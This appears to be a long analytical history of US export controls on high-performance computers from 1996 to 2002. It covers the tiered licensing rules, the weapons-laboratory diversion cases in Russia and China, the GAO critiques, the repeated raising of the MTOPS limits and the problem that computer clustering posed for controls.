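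The Defense Department officially listed high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare. The Commerce Department, by contrast, said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since many military tasks could be done on machines that were impossible to control. GAO treated the two positions as inconsistent, but they could both be true. Fast computers had clearly helped American forces, which already had the test data, software and trained people to use them. A country without those things would gain much less from the same computer, though nobody had worked out how much less.

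In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern used such computers and at what performance levels, whether this threatened the United States, and whether the computers could be controlled. These questions resemble the three Stanford premises, and Johnson raised them nearly three years after the study appeared.

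The Stanford group had meanwhile repeated its study. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found plenty of military uses for fast computers, but it was becoming difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be severely held back without a computer the United States could still control.

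A government review soon afterwards had the same trouble choosing a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported military applications at a range of MTOPS levels and said the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power.

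## How did licensing work, and did it keep computers out of weapons laboratories?

In January 1996 the Commerce Department introduced rules that based licence requirements on the buyer as well as the machine. It sorted countries into four tiers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a country's tier depended on its compliance with international agreements against the spread of weapons, its relations with the United States, and the risk that a computer sold there would end up with someone else.

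| Tier | Main members | Licence rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | None needed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, some former Eastern bloc states, South Africa | Needed above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and others | Needed above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Needed, and normally refused |

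Tier 3 had two limits because the Clinton administration wanted American companies to sell to civilian customers in China and Russia without supplying weapons programmes there.

### One sale to China

Suppose that in the summer of 1996 an American manufacturer wants to sell a server rated at 4,500 MTOPS to a Chinese university. The rating is between the two Tier 3 limits, so the sale needs a licence only if the university is a military customer. Under the 1996 rules, the manufacturer itself decides whether the university is one, which Johnston considers the most significant part of the reform.

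If the manufacturer concluded that the university was civilian, it could ship the server without prior government review under a "license exception", a standing permission for sales that meet certain conditions. It certified on the export documents that the sale met them. It also had to record the date, the intended use, and the name and address of the buyer and any middlemen, and report these to the Commerce Department afterwards.

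A manufacturer had to apply for a licence if it knew that the buyer was military, or worked on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Commerce then consulted other departments and decided case by case. Under the regulations, knowing included being aware of a high probability, and a company that deliberately avoided finding out also counted as knowing.

A manufacturer would have needed a licence to sell an 8,000-MTOPS server to any buyer, though officials generally approved such sales to civilians.

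There was a reasonable case for this arrangement, because manufacturers often know their customers better than officials in Washington do, and most of those customers were harmless. It also saved much paperwork. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) records that the number of computer licences issued fell from 395 a year after the change.

The manufacturer judged whether the buyer was civilian, and earned money only if it decided that the buyer was. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that under this system "the exporter makes money if it closes its eyes and holds its nose". Violations also became harder to prove, because the government now had to show that the exporter had known, or had reason to know, who the buyer really was. Previously, shipping a computer above the limit without a licence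 was itself the offence.

### Chelyabinsk-70, Arzamas-16 and Changsha

In 1996 Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to buy American computers openly. Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences to supply it. Russian officials argued they needed the computers to keep their existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests, while American critics feared Russia would use them to design new weapons. The Clinton administration refused both applications.

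In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had computers from another American company, Silicon Graphics, which had not obtained a licence. The computers were for the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports put their performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, and Mikhailov boasted that they were "10 times faster than any previously available in Russia".

The head of Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told the company the computers were for environmental science. The customer on the order was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and he said the company had been naive not to know that this was Chelyabinsk-70. The company could have checked within minutes, since Johnston reports that the institute's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives and that a directory published by the Commerce Department in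 1995 listed it as a weapons design facility.

Russia also obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement, and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States at first demanded the computers back. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that after two years of negotiation Russia agreed instead to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in October 1999. The centre was in Sarov, the present name of Arzamas-16, so the computers left the weapons laboratory but stayed in its town. The laboratory could presumably use them during the negotiations.

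The Chinese case began in December 1996, when a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer changed hands again before delivery, and in March 1997 it went to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology. The reseller told Sun that this was an educational institute, but it was a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army. Sun began trying to recover the computer after an American official passed on the findings of the embassy in Beijing. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It then said that the real buyer was a different company, which did have military ties, and that the end-use statements given to Sun were fictitious. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997.

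In these cases the performance limit worked, in that the sales required licences. The failure was in identifying the buyer. A rule requiring a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, whoever the buyer, might have stopped the Silicon Graphics sale, because an official would have had to look up the institute's name. Such a rule would not have stopped a determined smuggler. In August 1992, when the rules were stricter, a Texas company illegally exported computers to a nuclear equipment factory in China.

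Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that some Chinese buyers got around the limit by buying computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just below it, and then adding circuit boards that took the machines well above it.

The American government learned of the Chelyabinsk-70 computers because a minister bragged about them. Nobody can estimate from such cases how many diversions went undiscovered.

### The act of November 1997

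Congress responded by taking back from exporters the job of judging buyers. President Clinton signed the defence authorization act on 18 November 1997. His national security adviser had threatened a veto over its computer provisions, but the White House had withdrawn the threat before he signed.

McLoughlin and Fergusson present the act as partly a response to the Cox Committee's report. That can't be right, because the act predates the committee, which the House created in 1998, and the report was published in May 1999. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) and Johnston both attribute the act to the unlicensed exports to Russian weapons laboratories and the Chinese military. McLoughlin and Fergusson may have been thinking of Congress's later changes to the act, some of which followed the report.

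Under the new law, the manufacturer with the 4,500 MTOPS server had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping it to the Chinese university. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the manufacturer had to apply for a licence; otherwise it could ship, and Commerce had to check on the server after delivery. For a sale to a known military buyer, a manufacturer had to apply for a licence from the start.

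Congress also slowed future relaxations. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for notices, the President had to justify the change in a report and then wait six months.

Ten days left little time to investigate an unfamiliar foreign company. A November 1998 Defense Department study acknowledged that when the department had no information on a buyer, it assumed the buyer was legitimate. It also warned that a foreign buyer could appoint an American company to file the notice, and that this company might not know the computer's real purpose.

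The government objected to few sales. According to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), it approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Of these, 141 needed a licence because the buyer or the use might be sensitive.

| Country | Computers approved | Licensed as possibly sensitive | Share |
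|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 1,924 | 48 | 2.5% |
| Russia | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Israel | 458 | 4 | 0.9% |
| India | 113 | 79 | 69.9% |
| All Tier 3 | 4,092 | 141 | 3.4% |

It seems unlikely that Indian buyers were 28 times as likely as Chinese ones to have military connections, especially as state-owned companies in China often had close ties to the army. The figures probably reflect what American officials knew or worried about in each country more than they reflect actual military connections. They also leave out refused applications, and the Commerce Department objected that GAO's method was a misleading way to count sensitive sales. The low share of objections could mean either that the trade was mostly harmless or that officials couldn't tell which buyers were harmful.

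### Checking the computers after delivery

The Commerce Department was supposed to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country. In fiscal year 1998, companies exported 390 such computers, and the department completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. It told GAO that all 104 results were favourable.

Inspectors could check computers only where the host government let them in, and a government with something to hide is less likely to do that, so the 104 were not a random sample. A random sample would have made the result fairly reassuring, because at a diversion rate of 3%, a sample of that size would contain at least one diverted computer about 96% of the time.

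An inspection could confirm that a computer was still where the exporter had sent it, but finding out what it had been used for required an expert to go through its internal records. This was expensive and intrusive, and officials at the American weapons laboratories thought a user could easily disguise the work anyway. The embassy staff who usually carried out the inspections had no special training in computers.

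China, the biggest customer in Tier 3, was also the biggest obstacle to inspection. It refused all inspections on grounds of national sovereignty until June 1998, when it agreed to limited ones. According to the Cox Committee, China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out the inspections, and did not allow them more than six months after a computer arrived. The agreement did not cover computers already in China. By mid-November 1998, one inspection had taken place.

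According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the committee concluded that Chinese buyers had circumvented the export policy and that American officials had not properly monitored or enforced it. The blurred line between private and state-owned companies in China made it difficult to verify who was using a computer, and had resulted in military use.

The committee had limited evidence of diversion. It documented the Changsha case and several older violations, but otherwise argued that diversion was possible because nobody could rule it out. It calculated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, but did not know how China was using most of them. This uncertainty was a good reason for inspections, but it wasn't evidence that the computers were in weapons laboratories.

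The committee also found that Chinese and other foreign visitors were using fast computers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which no inspection abroad could have detected. This could count as a deemed export, but the Commerce Department could not recall the laboratories ever applying for a licence. The laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS.

The Clinton administration agreed that it needed to inspect computers in China, but thought that inspecting every site, regardless of the buyer's business or previous visits, would be ineffective and wasteful. The objection had some merit because the law covered every computer above a fixed speed. As ordinary servers became faster, inspectors had to visit more machines of little military interest. In October 1999 Congress allowed the speed threshold for inspections to rise with the one for notices. Even so, in January 2002 a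 Commerce Department official, Michael Garcia, testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, but Garcia also said that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

### Did controls hold back the Soviet Union?

CoCom's controls lasted 45 years, so any long-term effect of denying computers should be easiest to see in the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that CoCom's impact became clear after the bloc collapsed and outsiders could confirm the "woeful state" of its technology. Galeev and Sastry describe the smuggling in detail but still conclude that, "for all intents and purposes", the controls worked.

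This argument is inconclusive because we would expect a backward computer industry if the controls worked, but also if the Soviet economy was simply bad at making and using computers. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, which fell behind because it could not absorb what it obtained.

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology. The KGB set up a directorate for acquiring it in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were stealing technology around the world. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had obtained came through its intelligence services. The Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, calculated that these efforts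 had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

However, the CIA's figure is a share of what the Soviet Union had, so it doesn't measure how much more the country would have had if it could have bought computers freely.

There is also good evidence of waste in Soviet efforts to acquire and use Western technology. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes through different intelligence services. Installing unfamiliar equipment put managers' production quotas at risk. Soviet engineers who copied a Western factory usually finished after the West had moved on. Lind and Mastanduno repeat a story that Soviet customers made British exporters of chemical equipment change the instruction "open valve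 A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise.

Other specialists thought the controls had more effect. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports is the source of the valve story, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own programme, but the department's later calculation has a similar weakness, because the department tended to favour stricter controls and had a reason to emphasise how much had leaked. Lind and Mastanduno themselves accept that controls "likely mattered" and that their effect is difficult to separate from that of other factors.

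The two explanations overlap more than this debate suggests. A company that buys a computer legally also gets installation, spare parts, training and technical support, which smugglers do not provide. The controls may therefore have caused some of the Soviet failure to absorb Western computers, particularly in the years when supercomputers needed constant attention from their makers. This seems unlikely to have been the main problem, though, because Soviet industry also struggled with equipment it had bought openly, including the British chemical plant.

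Galeev and Sastry say that American VAX computers diverted in 1983 directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. A weapons laboratory that gets priority for money and talented people can make good use of a diverted computer even when the wider economy cannot.

### Did denial create new computer makers?

A common objection to export controls is that they encourage the target country to build its own machines. The usual example is India, which developed a supercomputer while Cray waited for permission to sell it one. The timing fits the objection, but India may have wanted an independent supply anyway. A three-year wait for a licence also gives a government an obvious reason to want its own supply, even if the licence is eventually granted.

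India's own computers did not replace American ones. According to GAO, the United States approved the export of 113 high-performance computers to India between 1997 and 1999, one of them rated at nearly 12,000 MTOPS. The Cray refusal may have created a competitor, but that competitor could not satisfy India's own demand.

In 1997 China unveiled Galaxy III, a computer rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, above the level at which any American sale to China needed a licence. But its builders used Western microprocessors, and the Cox Committee found that China could not mass-produce such machines economically and had no real high-performance computer industry. American rules made this kind of assembly fairly easy. According to GAO, exporters in 1999 could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian customers in China, along with most of the other parts for a computer with four or eight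 processors.

Denial is also a weak explanation for Galaxy III because American companies were already selling China computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without licences. The controls may have given Chinese engineers a reason to build the few machines they couldn't import, but national prestige and the wish for an independent supply would have been reason enough.

### The missing comparison

We can't measure what the controls achieved, because no country had the Soviet Union's economy and ambitions but free access to American computers. Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States or Japan doesn't help, because they differed from it in almost everything that affects a computer industry.

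Comparing China before and after 1996 looks like a more promising test. Under the relaxed rules, American companies exported 23 computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and they notified the government of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. If a lack of computing power had been holding back Chinese weapons, progress should have sped up afterwards. But China's halt to nuclear testing and its alleged theft of American warhead designs would also have affected its weapons programme, so a change would have had at least three possible causes. Such a change would also have been hard for the American government to recognise. GAO's *Changes in Controls Applied to the Export of High Performance Computers* (1998) criticised the government for not having worked out how Tier 3 countries might use the computers.

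Export controls very likely helped keep fast computers out of Russian weapons laboratories for a time. If Mikhailov's boast was accurate, the best computer in Russia before the Silicon Graphics machines arrived was rated at only about 450 MTOPS, when American weapon designers had computers many times faster. Lack of money was probably part of the reason, but his ministry had also been trying to buy American computers, and Washington had refused to license them. It is harder to say whether the delay made Russia's weapons any worse, because the country already had so much test data.

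## Why was the limit raised again and again?

In January 1996 an American company could sell a civilian customer in China a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By March 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised it five times in between, mainly arguing that computers of that speed were becoming too common to control.

### Three kinds of limit

American rules contained three kinds of limit. Computers above the control level counted as high-performance and were on the government's control list, so conditions applied to their export even if the seller needed no licence. The 1997 act required sellers to give ten days' notice before exporting a computer above the notification level, and they needed permission to export one above the licence level.

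The table shows when each limit changed for Tier 3, in MTOPS. An empty cell means no change.

| Date | Control level | Notification level | Licence level, civilian buyers | Licence level, military buyers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | none | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| November 1997 | | 2,000 | | |
| 3 August 1999 | | | 12,300 | |
| 23 January 2000 | | 6,500 | | 6,500 |
| 10 March 2000 | | | 20,000 | |
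| 14 August 2000 | | 12,500 | | 12,500 |
| 13 October 2000 | 6,500 (by this date) | | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 19 January 2001 | | | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 26 February 2001 | | 28,000 | | |
| 20 March 2001 | | 85,000 | | |
| 3 March 2002 | | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| 5 March 2002 | 28,000 | | | |
| 10 December 2003 | 190,000 | | | |

Where sources disagree, the table follows the rules printed in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. For example, GAO wrote that the licence level of 28,000 took effect immediately in August 2000, when President Clinton announced it, but the Bureau of Export Administration's rule, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), took effect on 13 October. President Bush announced the level of 190,000 on 2 January 2002, and it came into force on 3 March, according to the Federal Register (2002).

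The licence level for civilian buyers rose about 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling roughly every 15 months on average, but the pace was very uneven. The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. After the first rise, it went from 12,300 to 190,000 in 31 months, doubling about every eight months. For military buyers, the total increase was 95-fold.

GAO gives a much larger increase, nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002. It apparently compared two different kinds of limit, dividing the licence level of 190,000 MTOPS by the 195 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer in 1993.

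The same confusion was behind a dispute in 2002. GAO complained that the United States had raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stayed at 28,000. The Commerce Department replied that the American control level was also 28,000, and that faster computers qualified for a licence exception. GAO answered that the practical effect was the same, since the seller needed no licence. It added that some other members had no such exceptions, which gave American companies an advantage, and that other governments had complained.

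In the summer of 2002, a company could send a server of 100,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in China without a licence. But under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002), the customer could not resell the server abroad without permission or let citizens of countries such as Iran and North Korea use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the control level to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, 21 months after the licence level was raised.

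### The mass-market test

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review its computer limits every six months. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2001) says the reviews were meant to keep export controls from applying to mass-market products. In practice, officials asked manufacturers which computers they would soon be selling in large numbers and set the limit just above the performance of those machines.

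The first increase shows how closely the limits followed the manufacturers' plans. Intel expected to release a new version of its Pentium III Xeon processor by July 2000. The company's estimates, which GAO collected, put a computer with four of these processors at 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight at 12,251. The new licence levels were 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilians.

The size of the gap between the two limits also depended on which computers buyers could get. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, officials had judged that four-processor computers were easier to obtain or assemble than eight-processor ones. By autumn 2000 they thought this difference had disappeared, because better processors, circuit boards and operating systems were available worldwide. They therefore merged the limits, although buyers connected with nuclear, chemical, biological or missile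 programmes still needed a licence for any computer.

When officials calculated a new limit in August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100-MTOPS processor by the autumn, and a computer with four of these would reach about 24,000. They also expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. Officials set the limit at 28,000, about 8% above the faster of the two computers.

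This left very little room. The eight-processor computer must have used chips much slower than 6,100 MTOPS. A computer with eight of the new chips would reach around 48,000 MTOPS, far above a limit that had only just come into force. Five months after announcing the 28,000 limit, President Clinton announced one of 85,000.

The mass-market test estimates only what the Stanford studies call the lower bound. It leaves out the upper bound, which is the performance needed for the uses worth denying. A limit set this way will therefore rise past an important military use as soon as ordinary computers are fast enough for it.

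President Clinton more or less admitted this to Congress in July 1999. The computers he was releasing could help with advanced aircraft design, radar and sensors for detecting submarines, and he wrote that the government would have needed to control them if they had not been so widely available. By August 2000 many military buyers in Russia and China could buy a 12,500 MTOPS computer without a licence. By the Stanford group's 1995 estimates, that was enough for the strike aircraft, the shipboard missile sensor and the shallow-water sonar work described earlier.

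### Forecasts and sales

GAO objected in May 2000 that the government was raising limits based on what manufacturers said they would sell, when it could have looked at what they had sold. Manufacturers know their own plans best, but they also benefit when limits rise early. If their forecast is wrong, the government can lower the limit but can't recall computers already exported.

There was a practical reason for using forecasts, however. The 1997 act required a six-month wait, so a notification level based on sales figures would always have been at least six months out of date.

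Even with forecasts, the delay meant that a new level could already be due for replacement when it took effect. The notification level rose to 12,500 MTOPS on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the President had announced a rise to 28,000. The 28,000 level lasted 22 days, from 26 February to 20 March 2001. By then the waiting period was down to 60 days, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

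Sandia National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, suggested basing the limit on actual sales instead. Every six months, the Commerce Department would identify the processors that had recently entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. A company might also have to make 100 or 500 commercial sales of a new computer at home before exporting it to countries of concern without a licence.

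A sales index would have protected the government against optimistic forecasts, in effect making the mass-market test more accurate. But experts consulted by GAO doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official pointed out that the method still had nothing to do with national security.

American companies made most of these widely available computers. The Stanford group's 1998 study found that foreign manufacturers, apart from Japan's, had little influence on whether computers could be controlled. The President did not have to show that a foreign company sold a comparable machine, and for most fast computers he would have had trouble doing so.

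Buyers could assemble high-performance computers from American parts, most of which were uncontrolled. By May 2000 the limit for processors sent to civilian customers in China and Russia had risen from 1,900 to 3,500 MTOPS. American policy on parts thus helped make whole computers uncontrollable. Stricter rules on processors would have been hard to enforce, because manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands a month. The difficulty of controlling American parts is a different problem from foreign availability.

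### The industry's case

Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that went on sale in 1999, used Motorola's G4 processor. At 400 megahertz, the processor was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, according to figures that manufacturers gave GAO that October. The notification level was 2,000 MTOPS until the following January, so a desktop computer with a single processor counted as a high-performance computer. The seller had to give ten days' notice before shipping one to a university in China, and needed a licence if the buyer was military. A processor from Advanced Micro Devices, rated at 2,130, also exceeded the notification level, and Motorola expected a G4 rated at nearly 3,400 by December.

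A rule that treats a desktop computer this way is hard to defend, so the industry could easily argue for raising the limit that far. Its more general argument was about competition. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, industry groups warned Congress that restrictions would only lead customers to buy comparable computers from foreign companies.

The Clinton administration turned this into an argument about security. In July 1999 the President told Congress that keeping the old limits would significantly harm the American computer industry and its ability to make products with military uses. The reasoning was roughly that sales abroad help pay for the next generation of processors, and that the American armed forces benefit when the companies that make the best ones are based in the United States. In 2000 the Commerce Department similarly told GAO that the best response to other countries'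 computers was to ensure that the American military kept its access to the latest technology.

The argument depends on how many sales the controls prevented, and the licensing figures suggest they prevented few. According to *High Performance Computers*, in fiscal year 2000 the government approved 247 licences worth $259.6 million and refused five applications worth $2.9 million. It returned another 140 applications, worth $66.2 million, without a decision. Refusals made up about 1% of the value of the applications it decided.

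American manufacturers stood to lose few export sales of the most powerful computers. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. GAO concluded that losing sales of these computers would not materially affect American manufacturers.

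Licensing figures cover only the sales for which a company applied for a licence, so they leave out customers who bought something else rather than wait. Sun Microsystems complained to the Commerce Department that the government eventually approved most licences for Tier 2, which included most of South America and South-East Asia, but only after long delays and with complicated conditions. Sun wrote that customers came to see American suppliers as unreliable. In January 2001 the government abolished Tier 2 and said that its members posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States.

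Industry representatives also told Defense Department officials that China was the market that would matter in the long term, so current sales may understate what the companies stood to lose. This seems a good reason to release ordinary servers from the controls, because companies sell them in large numbers and those sales fund much of the work on new designs, but a much weaker reason to release computers for which the whole industry filed 16 license applications in a year.

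### GAO's objections

Before each rise in the notification level, Congress required the President to report on the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO found all of these reports inadequate.

The July 1999 report covered the first two subjects Congress had asked about, but it discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of assessing security. GAO could not judge whether the new limits were justified, because the President had not defined key terms or explained how he applied them. As late as 2002, neither the regulations nor the President's reports specified how many sales made a computer "widely available".

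GAO found larger gaps in the President's August 2000 report. The Defense Department agency responsible for the sections on military uses said it lacked the resources for its own review, so it took its information from the Stanford group's 1998 study. That study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report mentioned only 22.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because 125 of the 172 applications ran on computers of 20,000 MTOPS or less, which civilian buyers in Tier 3 could already get without a licence. But the other 47 were in the range that the President was about to release to civilians. He can have covered only a few of those, because 17 of his 22 examples ran at 21,000 MTOPS or below and he gave no specific level for the other five.

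On security, the President wrote that most countries in Tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with military applications, so there was little danger that they would divert computers and make good use of them. Defense officials said this claim came from the 1998 study. But the study said there was still too little government information to tell which countries could make good use of the computers. The President also acknowledged in his reports that Russia and China had the necessary expertise, so his reassurance did not apply to the two countries that worried Congress most.

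The Energy Department accepted GAO's findings and its proposal for a panel of experts to look for better controls. Commerce and Defense agreed with much of the criticism of the control system but said a panel was unnecessary because the government was already studying the matter. When GAO asked for documents describing this work, neither department provided any.

The Defense Department also defended the President's reports, saying that the military applications that benefit from fast computers were "almost ubiquitous" and that the reports gave examples. It had a point, because if almost every military activity benefits from more computing power, a complete list of uses will not show where to put the limit. But that was a reason to study which uses mattered most and which countries could carry them out, as the law required, and the department had not done so.

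### The rise to 190,000

The last increase had the weakest justification. In December 2001 President Bush told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002, and he named ten companies. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server as of May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was too little software and demand. A market research firm recorded no shipments of 32-processor Itanium servers in the first quarter of 2002.

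The forecast had come from the industry. Commerce and Defense officials said that an August 2001 letter from a coalition of computer companies had prompted the change. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign availability, but it told GAO that it had not because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said that they lacked the resources. GAO noted that semiconductor equipment makers had failed to persuade the department with a similar case, even though they had proof that foreign competitors were selling to the countries in question.

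GAO called the increase "premature" and cited government studies in which the risks looked more serious than the President had suggested. In April 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapon designers. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that fast computers could make a weapons programme harder to monitor by reducing or eliminating many of its visible signs, such as live tests.

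The Commerce Department said that its review had been thorough and that the industry's letter was not the only reason for it, since most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers. It conceded that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". But it argued that buyers could link slower computers to match the power of faster ones, and noted that GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason in 2000. GAO replied that linked computers were slower and harder to operate, and that the new limit would let foreign buyers avoid these problems. The Defense Department did not respond to the criticism and said only that it was reviewing the controls.

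The State Department agreed that the President's analysis had gaps but thought his conclusion was correct, because high-performance computers were already beyond effective control and weapon designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled machines, even if it took slightly longer. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. GAO took this as evidence of how much computing power the government was releasing from control without studying the consequences. The State Department thought GAO had missed that the same figure weakened the case for keeping any controls at all.

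GAO was right about the timing. A server that only one company makes and few customers have bought is not a mass-market product, and exporters filed so few applications a year that waiting until 2003 would have cost the industry very little. If the State Department's argument is correct, it is a reason to abolish the limit, but it does not explain why the new limit should have been 190,000. Defense officials told GAO that this figure was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses.

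## Why was MTOPS dropped, and what replaced it?

By 2000 American officials had two complaints about MTOPS. The formula ranked some computers in the wrong order, which a better formula could correct. It also rated machines individually, while people around the world were learning to link many small machines into a large one, a problem no formula could do much to solve.

### How clustering gets around a limit

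In a cluster, independent computers work together on one problem. Software divides the problem into parts and sends one to each machine over a network, and the machines exchange results as they work. In a weather forecast, for example, each computer might handle one patch of the map and exchange figures with the computers handling neighboring patches.

In May 1999 a technical advisory committee told the Commerce Department that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. At the time, civilian buyers in China needed a licence for any single computer above 7,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the 70,000 figure in February 2000. That August, President Clinton announced a limit of 28,000, which was still only about 40% of what clusters had reached. GAO noted that Clinton's reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clustering but did not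 mention that clusters had already passed the new limits.

In the autumn of 2000, a Chinese university that wanted 70,000 MTOPS could have bought 35 computers rated at 2,000 each, and the sellers would not have needed a licence or had to notify the US government. If the government had lowered the limit, the university could have bought more, smaller computers. To stop it, the government would have had to control 2,000-MTOPS computers, which by then were ordinary desktops.

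Livermore estimated that linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Some of the software was free on the internet, and computer science departments around the world taught the necessary programming. One Indian computing centre advertised its clusters even though it was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers too likely to divert computers to weapons programmes.

The 70,000 figure somewhat overstates how well clusters performed. GAO warned that adding up the ratings of linked machines is inaccurate because it leaves out the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. According to Livermore, commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio applied to the 70,000 MTOPS cluster, the cluster would have matched a single machine rated at about 23,000 MTOPS. That rating was well above the limit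 in May 1999 but below the one in force by the end of 2000.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but stressed that a cluster was harder to run than to build. A computing centre had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines, disks and archives. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software that did this automatically, while the owner of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Officials at Livermore thought this would be much less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

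Clusters were also unsuited to some work, such as the submarine simulations and battlefield systems described earlier. President Clinton's August 2000 report acknowledged that a small number of applications still required traditional computers, but did not identify them. In April 2001 the Pentagon commissioned a quick study of whether it still needed vector supercomputers. *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, based on interviews with users and programmers in ten fields, found that the need depended on the application. Clustering therefore made a limit on ordinary servers rather pointless, even though clusters could not replace every large computer.

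### Three reports on the whole system

Between December 2000 and June 2001, three groups published reports on the computer controls. All three wanted MTOPS dropped but disagreed about what should follow.

GAO called the system ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. But GAO did not recommend abandoning controls, and it suggested that limits might still work for computers that could do tasks a cluster could not.

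A Pentagon report dated 2 February 2001 went further. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers. According to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), the report concluded that by late 1999 buyers could easily get around MTOPS controls. It recommended abandoning the controls and protecting the specialised programs that the American military runs.

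The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wanted to end all export controls on computer hardware. Its 28-member commission, which included people from the computer industry, wrote that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance". Washington Technology's *Study* (2001) reports that the commission also argued that powerful computers were not essential for building weapons, and that the United States would do better to adopt new technology faster than its rivals.

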